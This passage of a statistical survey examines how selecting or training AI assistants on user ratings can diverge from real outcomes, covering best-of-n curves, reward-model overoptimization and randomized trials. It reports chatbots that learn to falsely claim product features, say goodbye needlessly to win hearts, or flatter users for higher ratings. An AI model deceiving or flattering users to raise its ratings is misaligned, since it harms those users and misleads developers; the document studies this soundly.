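The ordinary bootstrap fails for this coefficient, as it does for extreme percentiles. Choudhury, Das and Ghosh (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory of Tail Dependence Measures for Checkerboard Copula*, explain that the estimate depends on a few extreme cases, and resampling does not reproduce their variability correctly. They use a multiplier bootstrap instead, which keeps every case but gives each a random positive weight, then recomputes both sets of ranks and the coefficient with these weights. Repeating this several hundred times shows how much the estimate varies.

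In the simulations, nominal 90% intervals contained the true coefficient 86% to 91% of the time. Their average width fell from about 0.20 with 500 pairs to 0.11 with 2,000. These results are encouraging, but there are two reasons for caution.

The simulated coefficients were 0.707 and 0.586, so the study did not test how the intervals behave when the coefficient is zero. Some settings treated up to 935 of 2,000 cases as the tail. That did little harm with the simulated copula, whose λ(p) is almost constant over that range. In dataset A, the same threshold would give an estimate of about 0.65, and an interval around it would exclude the true value of zero.

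The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. In one setting with 2,000 pairs, the mean squared error was 0.00009, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.01. The intervals in that setting were 0.11 wide and missed the true value 9% of the time, but intervals that wide around such accurate estimates should almost never miss it.

Estimating λ(p) at a fixed threshold is easier, and Garcin and Nicolas's variance formula shows roughly how much data it takes. Suppose an analyst wants to test whether λ(p) differs from the value expected in A, with 80% power at the 5% level:

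| Actual data | Share p | Value in A | Actual value | Conversations in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10% | 0.32 | 0.23 | About 1,400 |
| C | 10% | 0.32 | 0.30 | More than 20,000 |
| C | 1% | 0.13 | 0.30 | About 3,500 |

Distinguishing B from A this way takes about three times as many conversations as the 460 needed to do so by comparing correlations within the top decile, because the count records only whether each outcome passed a threshold. C is nearly indistinguishable from A at the top 10% but fairly easy to identify at the top 1%, even though that group contains only 35 of the 3,500 conversations. A single threshold can therefore be misleading, so it is safer to plot λ(p) over a range of thresholds.

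### Tied ratings on a five-point scale

All these methods assume that ratings put conversations in a clear order, but on a five-point scale, thousands of conversations can share the top rating. Sklar's theorem still guarantees that a copula exists, but not that it is unique. The data determine the copula only at the boundaries between ratings. For example, if 40% of conversations got a five, the data determine C(0.6, v) for every v, but not C(0.9, v), because no rating separates the top 10% from the rest of the fives.

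Suppose that 15% of those fives had outcomes in the top decile. They make up 6% of all conversations. The estimate of λ(10%) depends entirely on how the analyst breaks the ties:

- If the fives with the best outcomes get the highest ranks, all of that 6% falls in the top 10% of ratings, and λ(10%) is 0.60.
- If the fives with the worst outcomes get the highest ranks, λ(10%) is 0.
- If the order is random, λ(10%) is 0.15 on average.
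- If all fives get their average rank of 0.8, no conversation is in the top 10% of ratings, and λ(10%) is undefined.

Each of these choices is consistent with the same ratings and outcomes. If the software breaks ties by row order, the result depends on the file's sort order.

Random tie-breaking corresponds to the *checkerboard copula*, which spreads tied cases evenly over the ranks they share. Choudhury and colleagues cite a proof that it has the highest entropy of all copulas that agree with the data at the boundaries, so it adds the least information of its own. But it also makes the tail-dependence coefficient zero, whatever the outcomes were. Only a share p of all conversations can have outcomes in the top p, and 40% of conversations are rated five, so at most a share p/0.4 of the fives can have such outcomes. This bound goes to zero as p does.

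Using a finer scale or averaging several people's ratings reduces ties. If neither is possible, the analyst can still report the shares of fives that were followed by top-decile and bottom-decile outcomes, and compare them with the same shares for fours. This doesn't require breaking ties among the ratings. Ties in the outcome cause the same problem, and an outcome recorded only as success or failure has no meaningful top decile.

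None of the studies of ratings and later outcomes described so far reports a tail-dependence coefficient. Garcin and Nicolas apply their estimator to stock markets, as does Ferreira. The five-point ratings of AI assistants that Liang and colleagues collected, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that Sharma and colleagues analyzed, are too coarse for estimating the coefficient.

The NIH grant data come closer because they include finely graded scores and citation counts. Li and Agha found that the best-scored grants produced more of the most cited 0.1% of articles, a related measure of joint extremes. An analyst could compute λ(p) from the same data, but only for the copula of funded grants.

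## Outcome curves computed from existing ratings

A developer who has logged conversations with both ratings and outcomes can compute what the average outcome would have been under increasingly strict selection by rating, instead of estimating a tail-dependence coefficient. For best-of-n, the developer can do this by reweighting the logged responses, without generating new ones.

### Weighting outcomes by rating rank

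Let u again be a conversation's rating rank, scaled from 0 to 1. If someone draws n conversations at random, the chance that all of them rank below u is uⁿ. The highest rank in the draw therefore has the density n × u^(n−1), the derivative of uⁿ, and

average outcome of best-of-n = ∫₀¹ m(u) × n u^(n−1) du

where m(u) is the average outcome at rank u. This is the outcome-by-rating curve multiplied by a weight. With n = 1 every conversation has weight 1. With n = 10 the top-rated conversation has weight 10 and the median one has weight 0.02.

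| n | Average outcome in A | Average outcome in B | KL divergence | Effective number of pairs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 5,600 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 1.40 | 1,900 |
| 30 | 1.02 | 0.51 | 2.43 | 660 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.33 | 3.62 | 199 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.03 | 5.91 | 20 |

The curve for A keeps rising, while the curve for B peaks near n = 10 and then falls almost back to its starting value. Dataset C, whose average outcomes match B's, has the same curve as B.

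B's peak under best-of-n is 0.59, lower than the 0.66 from keeping the top 15% of conversations. Best-of-n selects conversations across a wider range of ratings than a fixed threshold does. At n = 10, 35% of the selected conversations lie below the 90th percentile, while others lie far above it, where B's outcomes are poor.

### Estimating the curve from a finite log

Suppose the log contains N pairs, sorted from the lowest rating to the highest, and yᵢ is the outcome of the i-th. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate for best-of-n is

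Σ yᵢ × C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

The fraction is the chance that conversation i has the highest rating in a random draw of n, because the other n − 1 must come from the i − 1 conversations below it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used this estimator, which earlier work at OpenAI had introduced. The estimator is unbiased and varies less than an average over repeated random draws.

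If five conversations, ordered from lowest to highest rating, have outcomes 1, 2, 4, 5 and 3, the estimates for n = 1 to 5 are 3.0, 3.7, 3.7, 3.4 and 3.0. The last estimate is the outcome of the single top-rated conversation, so the decline is weak evidence of a real trend.

The effective number of pairs makes this concern precise. When weights average 1, a weighted average is about as precise as an unweighted one over a share of the data equal to 1 divided by the mean squared weight. For best-of-n the mean squared weight is ∫ n² u^(2n−2) du = n² / (2n − 1), so the effective share is

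(2n − 1) / n²

A log of 10,000 pairs from dataset B gives a standard error of about 0.02 at n = 10, 0.06 at n = 100 and 0.19 at n = 1,000. The first two errors are small enough to show clearly that best-of-100 does worse than best-of-10, and about 3,000 pairs would be enough to detect this difference with 80% power. The error at n = 1,000 is too large to tell whether best-of-1,000 is better or worse than no selection.

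The highest point of an estimated curve also tends to be too high, since luck is part of why it is the highest. A developer can avoid this by choosing n with one half of the log and estimating the average outcome at that n with the other half.

Tied ratings limit how strong a selection the curve can measure. If 40% of conversations got five out of five, best-of-10 selects a five 99.4% of the time. Beyond that, increasing n amounts to picking at random among the fives, so the curve levels off at their average outcome. This plateau comes from the rating scale and is not evidence that stronger selection would be harmless.

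### KL divergence as a measure of optimization strength

Researchers often plot such curves against KL divergence instead of n. For each response the new system produces, they divide the new system's probability of producing it by the original system's. KL divergence is the average logarithm of these ratios, and it is zero if both systems have the same probability of producing each response.

For best-of-n the ratio at rank u is the weight n u^(n−1). The average of log u among selected responses is −1/n, so

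KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. Neither the ratings nor the outcomes enter the formula, provided there are no ties. KL grows slowly, and going from n = 100 to n = 1,000 adds only 2.3.

The square root of KL is a convenient horizontal axis because dataset A's curve is then almost straight, with an average outcome between 0.64 and 0.67 times √KL at every n in the table. A clear downward bend is a sign that ratings predict outcomes less well among the highest-rated items than they do in A.

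Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that if true values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, selecting responses with divergence K can raise their average true value by at most σ√(2K). At n = 100, this limit is 2.69 standard deviations. Selection with perfect ratings would gain 2.51, and A gains half of that.

### Mixed requests and missing responses

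In practice, a developer applies best-of-n to several responses to the same request. A log usually contains one response per request, so ranking the logged responses together compares answers to easy requests with answers to hard ones.

Suppose half of all requests are easy and half are hard, every answer to an easy request is rated higher than any answer to a hard one, and average outcomes are 1 for easy requests and −1 for hard ones. Within each kind of request, ratings are unrelated to outcomes. The average outcome for best-of-10 computed from the pooled log is almost 1, because the highest-rated of ten answers nearly always comes from an easy request. But using best-of-10 would not improve outcomes, because users would still send the same mix of easy and hard requests.

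Pooling can also produce a false decline. People with serious problems might rate a thoughtful answer especially highly because they are grateful for it, and still fare worse than others a month later. The pooled curve would then fall at the highest ratings even if, for each person, the higher-rated of two answers led to the better outcome.

Aouad and colleagues avoid the problem by generating 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts and measuring gains from each prompt's own average. They could do this because a model scored every response. Someone who asks for advice normally acts on one answer, so the other answers have no outcomes. With an ordinary log, a developer can at best rank conversations within groups of similar requests, much as Li and Agha compared grants within the same committee and year, but requests within a group will still differ in difficulty.

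The other limit is that reweighting cannot show responses that are missing from the log. Best-of-n makes any response at most n times as common as before, because the weight n u^(n−1) never exceeds n. Training has no such limit and may produce responses that the log does not contain. Aouad and colleagues imitate training with a KL penalty by weighting each existing response in proportion to e^(b × score), where a larger b means stronger optimization. This approximates the ideal result of such training if the pool covers the responses that matter, but it also cannot show new responses.

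### Where these curves came from

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how far developers can optimize against a *reward model* before true performance falls. A reward model is trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the comparisons. They then selected responses by a small model's score, which corresponds to the rating here, and recorded the gold score, which corresponds to the outcome.

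With d = √KL, the gold score under best-of-n followed

gold score = d × (α − βd)

The coefficient α sets the initial gain, and β sets the bend. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Dataset B's curve has nearly the same proportions. It peaks at d = 1.2 and returns to zero at about d = 2.5, around n = 1,300.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where KL is about 10. They report that it predicted the results accurately, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. β shrank as the small reward models got larger, so selection could go further before it did harm. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size hardly improved on guessing.

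They also optimized by reinforcement learning, which trains the assistant to get high scores. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, and the gold score followed a different formula, d × (α − β log d). KL is therefore a poor way to compare optimization strength between methods, though it works well within a single method.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they used a model's scores as the ground truth. Gao and colleagues say that their setting leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. Two reward models may also share errors that comparing them cannot reveal. Above all, the gold score predicts immediate preference, so the curves do not show whether a user was better off weeks later.

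Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train each smaller reward model. Their theory predicts that the highest attainable gain grows as √log M. If the gain is exactly proportional to √log M, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 41%. The prediction fitted the data well, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model, but a law in log M fitted that model's data almost as well, at 0.990. For the two larger reward models, the tests favoured √log M.

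The curves extend to n = 8,192, the size of the pool for each prompt. At that point the estimate uses one response per prompt, or 128 responses in all, so the right-hand end of each curve is much less certain than you would expect from the number of generated responses.

### Curves scored by correct answers

Yes-or-no correctness is a better stand-in for an outcome than another model's score. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model (Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters) answer test questions, selected answers with a reward model, and checked whether the selected answers were right. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

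Their explanation is that a larger n produces more answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and that some of these score highly for superficial reasons. To test a remedy, they trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. When this network predicts badly, the answer is probably unusual, so they subtracted a penalty from the answer's score. With the penalty, accuracy on grade-school mathematics peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512.

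On the reasoning tasks, however, selecting by the penalty alone reached 22.1% at n = 512, while combining the penalty with the reward model reached 11.0%, so the reward model's scores made selection worse. The collapse to 1.7% is therefore stronger evidence that the reward model was unsuitable than that best-of-n fails in general. It is compatible with Gui and colleagues' finding that such failures were rare in the pools they examined.

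### Errors among the highest-scored responses

Mistakes at the top of the scale matter more than mistakes elsewhere, because that is where the weights are. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, prove a version of this for training with a KL penalty. They scale true quality so that it is spread evenly from 0 to 1 among the original responses, and assume that the reward model only rearranges the responses, giving quality q the score f(q), with scores also spread evenly from 0 to 1. If β is now the strength of the penalty, the average true quality after ideal training is

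∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

Here f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of a response with score u. The formula has the same structure as the best-of-n formula, with the weight e^(u/β) instead of u^(n−1). The KL divergence depends only on β, so the theorem compares different patterns of error at equal optimization strength.

Zhang and colleagues calculate curves for reward models that put part of the responses in exactly reverse order. Best-of-n weights give similar results:

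| Order given by the reward model | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Top 10% reversed | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Bottom 90% reversed | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A reward model that ranks the best tenth of responses correctly but the other nine tenths in reverse is nearly perfect for best-of-n selection at n = 100. The overall correlation between its scores and true quality would be a very misleading measure of its performance there.

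The table also shows that reversing the top tenth does limited damage, since every response in that group is good and quality never falls below 0.90. A collapse like the one in dataset B requires poor responses to reach the top of the scale, which happens in this model only if the reversed share is large. The theorem also assumes there is no random error, so two responses of equal quality always get the same score. With random error, the formula still holds if f⁻¹(u) is replaced by the average quality at score u, which is again the outcome-by-rating curve.

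In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with rubrics, lists of yes-or-no criteria that another model checks. They refined the rubrics by having OpenAI's GPT-4.1 find differences between two good responses and turn these into new criteria. They then measured how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's own preferences, separately for pairs of strong responses and pairs of weak ones. Win rates are for health questions, against a stronger version of the trained model:

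| Rubric | Agreement on strong responses | Agreement on weak responses | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| Refined with one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| Refined with one excellent pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Refined with four excellent pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Refined with four excellent, varied pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

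(Ties counted as disagreement, so values below 50% are not worse than guessing.)

The second and third rows fit the theory best. The rubric from the excellent pair was more accurate on strong responses and slightly less accurate on weak ones, and training with it worked better. But each agreement figure comes from 1,000 prompts and has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so these differences are not firmly established. The last two rows don't fit the theory, because lower agreement on strong responses came with a higher win rate. The rubrics probably differed in more than their accuracy on strong responses.

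GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also picked the winners, which favours models that learned its preferences. On an external health benchmark with criteria written by experts, the gain was smaller but appeared real, from 0.300 to 0.351. In longer training runs, models trained with the initial rubric peaked early and then declined. The most refined rubric delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

### Competition between right and wrong answers

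When each answer is either right or wrong, the turning point of the curve has a simple approximate formula. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* assumes that the scores of right answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of n normal scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. If μ_c > μ_w but σ_w > σ_c, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one when

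μ_c + σ_c √(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w √(2 log n)

Solving for n gives

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

For one reward model on grade-school mathematics, right answers had a mean score of −2.8 and a variance of 0.49, and wrong answers had a mean of −4.0 and a variance of 1.4. The means differ by 1.2 and the standard deviations, 0.70 and 1.18, differ by 0.48, so n* = exp(1.2² / (2 × 0.48²)), or about 22.

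This number is only a rough guide. The formula takes the exponential of a squared ratio, so a small error in the gap between the means changes the result a lot. A gap of 1.1 would give 13, and a gap of 1.3 would give 37. The paper also describes n* as the scale at which the two maxima meet, not as the exact optimum. If half of the answers are right, direct calculation with these numbers shows accuracy peaking at about 75% near n = 7 and falling only to 71% at n = 22.

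In the outcome-by-rating curve computed from the same numbers, the share of right answers rises with the score up to about −2.2 and falls above it. The location of this peak does not depend on how many answers are right overall, so it is a more stable description of the problem than n*.

The paper tests the theory on 2,878 combinations of a problem and an answering model, with 10,000 answers for each. About 71% of cases met both conditions for an eventual decline. Yet for the four reward models with tabulated results, accuracy over all problems kept rising up to n = 8,192. With one of these reward models, it rose from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5% at n = 8,192. This may be partly because many turning points lie beyond any practical n. Scores are also often not normally distributed. For the same reward model, on one set of problems, the scores of wrong answers passed a test of normality only 9%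 of the time.

The rising average also hid problems on which selection failed. Among those that the paper classifies as declining, accuracy with this reward model fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. The size of that drop is uncertain because, by the formula for the effective share, the 10,000 answers to a problem give an effective sample size of only about two at n = 8,192. Choosing problems because they declined also exaggerates the drop.

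The proposed stopping rule is meant to detect the turning point without labels for which answers are right. After at least 32 answers, the system fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of the right answers. If the other distribution is wider and the estimated n* is no larger than the number of answers so far, the system stops and returns the best-scored answer.

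With a planned maximum of 8,192 answers, the rule reduced compute by 21% to 32% across the four reward models, while accuracy over all problems changed by between −0.1 and +0.7 percentage points. On the declining problems, with the reward model just described, the rule raised accuracy from 4.9% to 8.6%, still far below the 15.7% at n = 32. At smaller budgets it sometimes lowered accuracy by up to 0.4 points. It did about as well as five versions of an earlier stopping rule at an equal budget of 64 answers. At 512 answers it reached 33.5% accuracy, compared with 31.5% to 32.4% for the earlier versions.

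The evidence for the savings is therefore stronger than the evidence for protection against overrated answers. The rule also depends on the scores forming two groups, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. Well-being or regret a month later varies by degree and may not split the scores this way, so a developer would have to estimate the turning point from logged outcomes.

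## Outcome curves measured by training or steering assistants

A developer can also change the assistant, give different versions to different people, and measure how those people fare. Unlike reweighting logs, this produces responses that the log lacks and lets the developer assign versions at random, so the groups of users differ only by chance.

Without random assignment, the cause of an outcome is often unclear. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) give the example of someone who becomes more isolated while using an assistant. The assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the person may have turned to the assistant because of the isolation, or both may be true. Random assignment spreads such people evenly across the versions of the assistant.

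Each version's average rating and average outcome give one point on the curve. If the average rating rises from one version to the next while the average outcome falls, optimization has done harm. Comparing only the top-rated conversations of two versions is less reliable, because users give their ratings after they are assigned to a version. If half the users of one version give it a five but only a tenth of the other version's users do, the two groups giving fives are made up of different kinds of people.

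### Shopping advice trained on immediate ratings

Liang and colleagues first trained their chatbots on simulated customers. As in their study of 200 human shoppers, each customer needed one feature, such as 8K resolution, and chose from three products. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, played the customers, made their decisions and compared each chatbot's answers.

The outcome, "true utility", was −1 if the customer bought a product without the required feature, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid.

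Liang and colleagues used two main training methods. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the chatbot keeps writing new answers during training and a reward model scores them. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the chatbot learns from a fixed set of compared answers. Each method used either immediate feedback or feedback given after a simulated outcome ("hindsight"). The table gives the results at the end of training, with all ratings converted to a five-point scale. The human ratings are those people gave before learning the outcome.

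| Who used the chatbot | Training | Feedback | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers | PPO | Immediate | 4.94 | −0.71 |
| Simulated customers | PPO | Hindsight | 3.82 | 0.18 |
| Simulated customers | DPO | Immediate | 4.90 | −0.51 |
| Simulated customers | DPO | Hindsight | 3.70 | 0.18 |
| People | DPO | Immediate | 3.74 | −0.16 |
| People | DPO | Hindsight | 3.69 | 0.43 |

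With immediate feedback, simulated ratings rose during training while utility fell. A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought a product without the feature they needed, because only those purchases have a utility below zero. Almost all the ratings were fives by then, so nobody could have found the problem by analyzing the top decile of ratings.

Liang and colleagues attribute the decline to immediate ratings, which require the customer to predict how the purchase will turn out. The chatbot's words influence that prediction, so a chatbot that falsely claims 8K resolution gets a better rating. Hindsight feedback removes the incentive to make false claims because a separate simulation determines whether the product fits, regardless of what the chatbot said.

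PPO led to significantly lower utility than DPO, although the ratings were almost the same, possibly because PPO let the chatbot find misleading answers that the fixed set did not contain. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the result is weak evidence that new responses caused the difference.

Simulated utility fell steadily from the start of training, unlike in dataset B, where mild selection helps before strict selection harms. Ratings and outcomes therefore moved in opposite directions throughout. This is worse than tail divergence but easier to detect, because comparing an early version with a later one is enough.

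The human participants used a different model, Llama 3 8B, which Liang and colleagues had trained with DPO. The participants were harder to please than the simulated customers, and fewer of them made bad purchases. The mean and standard deviation of their utility scores imply that about half of those who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback bought an unsuitable product, compared with about 6% to 15% of those who used the hindsight chatbot.

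The difference in utility, 0.59, is more than five times its standard error if the 200 participants count as independent. However, there were only ten shopping scenarios, and the chatbots' answers were written in advance, so the ten people who used the same chatbot in the same scenario could see the same text. The result is strong evidence about those ten scenarios but weaker evidence about others.

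No participant used the chatbot as it was before either kind of training. The human study therefore shows that hindsight feedback gave better results than immediate feedback, but it does not show that immediate feedback made the chatbot worse. The evidence for a decline during training comes only from simulated customers.

Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a short follow-up can miss. Suppose each week's benefit counts 0.9 times as much as the previous week's. A four-week follow-up then misses up to 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the largest possible difference between two assistants. It takes 22 weeks to bring this below 10%. These are worst cases, in which one assistant's outcomes after the follow-up are as good as possible and the other's are as bad as possible.

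### Heart reactions at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested optimization on real users of Meta's chatbot. Users can attach a heart to a reply, and about 0.1% of replies get one.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were associated with retention, defined as being active 8 to 14 days after the first day of use. After adjusting for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, they found that users whose share of replies with hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of retention. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 8% higher odds would raise a retention rate of 30% to 31.6%.) This association does not show that hearts measure something that causes retention, because people who liked the chatbot from the start may have both given hearts and come back.

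They then trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart. For each of ten earlier versions of the chatbot, they compared the reward model's average prediction on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts with the change in hearts when real users tried that version. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, Fisher's formula gives a 95% interval from 0.80 to 0.99. Nobody had trained these versions directly to get hearts, so the correlation describes conditions before optimization.

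To see what optimizing for predicted hearts would do, Han and colleagues trained three versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They randomly assigned users to the versions and collected about a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Predicted score | Hearts per million replies | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
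|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0221 | 1,000 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.0260 | 1,097 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.0293 | 1,280 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The predicted scores rose by 18% and 33%, both within the 95% intervals for the actual increases (0.7% to 18.7% and 18.7% to 37.4%). The reward model therefore still predicted hearts reasonably well at these strengths of optimization.

Those intervals are probably too narrow. Han and colleagues assigned users at random but calculated the standard errors as if every prompt came from a different person. Some people give hearts often and others never do, so reactions from the same user are correlated. If each user sends m prompts and the correlation between a user's reactions is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten prompts per user and a correlation of only 0.02, that factor is 1.18, and the 9.7% increase would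 no longer be significant. The 28% increase would remain significant up to a factor of about nine.

Han and colleagues describe the change in helpfulness as falls of 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores come from a reward model trained on comparisons. Adding the same constant to every score would change the percentages but not which reply scores higher. Differences between scores are easier to interpret. If the scores follow the usual formula for such models, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original version's reply to the most optimized version's about 56% of the time. The gap of 0.07 corresponds to 52%.

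The helpfulness score also predicts how annotators would judge a reply, so it doesn't measure a later outcome for the user. Han and colleagues generally found a positive correlation between hearts and helpfulness, yet training for hearts lowered helpfulness. This may be partly because adding weight on hearts reduced helpfulness's share of the total weight from 70% to 54%. Giving the same weight to an unrelated goal instead would show how much of the decline comes from hearts themselves.

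The visible changes were in tone. Replies became more cheerful, and the two versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when there was no reason to, presumably because users often give hearts when a conversation ends. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. Increasing the share of such replies from 0.72% to 2.8% would therefore raise hearts by only about 2%, so the farewells explain little of the 28% increase in hearts.

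Han and colleagues do not report retention for the three versions. The strongest version raised the share of replies with hearts by 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts cause people to stay, at 8% higher odds of retention per ten points, that increase would raise the odds by only about 0.02%. The change in tone could itself have a larger effect on retention, in either direction, but measuring it would require retention data from the three groups.

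A developer still could not tell from retention whether users benefited. Someone may come back out of habit, or stop using the assistant because it solved the problem.

### Five doses of a friendlier assistant

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports trials that separately measured how much people liked an assistant, how much they wanted to keep using it, and their well-being. The researchers changed the assistant with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal activations while it processes text. They set the dose by multiplying the vector by a number, λ. Positive values made the assistant warmer and more likely to seek friendship, negative values made it colder and more formal, and zero left it unchanged.

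In the main trial, the researchers randomly assigned about 400 people to each of five doses from −1 to 1. Participants talked with the assistant for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and drop-out did not differ between the groups. A steering vector keeps the dose stable even if users ask for a different style. In tests with simulated requests such as "act more like a tool", steered models changed by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while models given only instructions changed by about 4 points.

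On scales from 0 to 100, people rated assistants with a positive dose an average of 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than assistants with a negative dose. Both ratings peaked at a dose of 0.5. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between positive and negative doses. The engagement advantage shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, so a developer who collected ratings only once would overestimate how much people like such an assistant after a month.

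The outcomes did not follow the ratings. The difference between positive and negative doses was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). But people with a positive dose felt 6 points sadder out of 100 when the week's conversations ended, and were about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. Across all doses, 23% of participants came to want the assistant more while liking it less, which is a good reason not to treat retention as a sign of benefit.

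The narrow intervals make a large average effect on health unlikely, at least over one month. They are weaker evidence about single doses, because each side of the comparison combines two doses. If a dose of 1 lowered emotional health by 0.1 standard deviations and the other doses had no effect, the combined difference would be only 0.05.

The trial also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or politics. Those who discussed emotional topics found the assistant 2.1 points more likeable on average, but their emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations lower at the end. They also rated the assistant 4.3 points less helpful, so whether the ratings and the outcome differed in the same direction depends on which rating one uses.

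Dose differs from optimization strength because ratings peak at a dose of 0.5, so training for higher ratings would push an assistant towards that dose and not beyond it. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 behaved like one with a dose of 0.28. A developer who trains on such ratings therefore mainly needs to know the outcomes between 0.28 and 0.5. Outcomes at a dose of 1 are less relevant because people rate that assistant lower than one at 0.5.

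### Randomized trials from 2026

A trial of flattering assistants comes closer to showing higher ratings together with a worse outcome. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of four groups for three weeks. Three of the groups discussed personal matters with an assistant every other day. The assistant agreed with people in the first group, was neutral with the second, and challenged the views of the third. The fourth group used no assistant.

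After each session, people with the agreeable assistant felt more understood, found the conversation more helpful and were in a better mood than those with either of the other two. Over the three weeks, however, they reported being less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral assistant. The averages were 5.51 and 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

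The finding needs replication. Ibrahim and colleagues listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure. Several other outcomes, including time spent with others and feeling understood by them, did not differ significantly between the groups. Social satisfaction was also self-reported, and people may have judged their friends against a more attentive listener.

The agreeable assistant would still get higher ratings. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. A developer who followed their choice would pick the version associated with lower social satisfaction. Like the other trials, this one compares only group averages.

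Akbulut and colleagues compared an assistant that had no personal information with two personalised ones, one using earlier conversations and the other a survey. Their 992 participants asked for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Perceived usefulness and closeness changed mainly with repeated use, whichever version people had. The study also covered regret about sharing personal information with the assistant, but five days is a short time for such regret to develop. The three versions differed in the information they used, not in how strongly they were optimised for ratings.

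### How many people each group needs

The differences in these trials are small, so the size of each group matters. Let n be the number of people in each group and d the true difference between two groups, in standard deviations of the outcome. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n). For 80% power at the 5% level, d must be 2.80 times that error, which gives

n = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

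A trial needs four times as many people to detect a difference half as large. If the researchers measure the outcome before the trial and adjust for it, they can multiply the required number of people by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the earlier and later measurements.

| Difference in standard deviations | People per group | People per group if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 175 | 63 |
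| 0.20 | 390 | 140 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 570 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 2,260 |

In the steering trial, adjusting for a starting measurement roughly halved the width of the interval for emotional health. About 1,820 people finished the trial, with roughly 730 on each side of the comparison between positive and negative doses. When comparing two single doses with 400 people each, the trial could detect a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations with adjustment and 0.2 without it. Many outcomes, such as regret about a purchase, can't be adjusted this way because they have no starting value.

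For an outcome with two values, such as whether someone returned a product, the number of people needed depends on the two rates being compared. Liang and colleagues' hindsight chatbot had a regret rate of 23%, and detecting a rise from that rate to 28% takes about 1,190 people per group.

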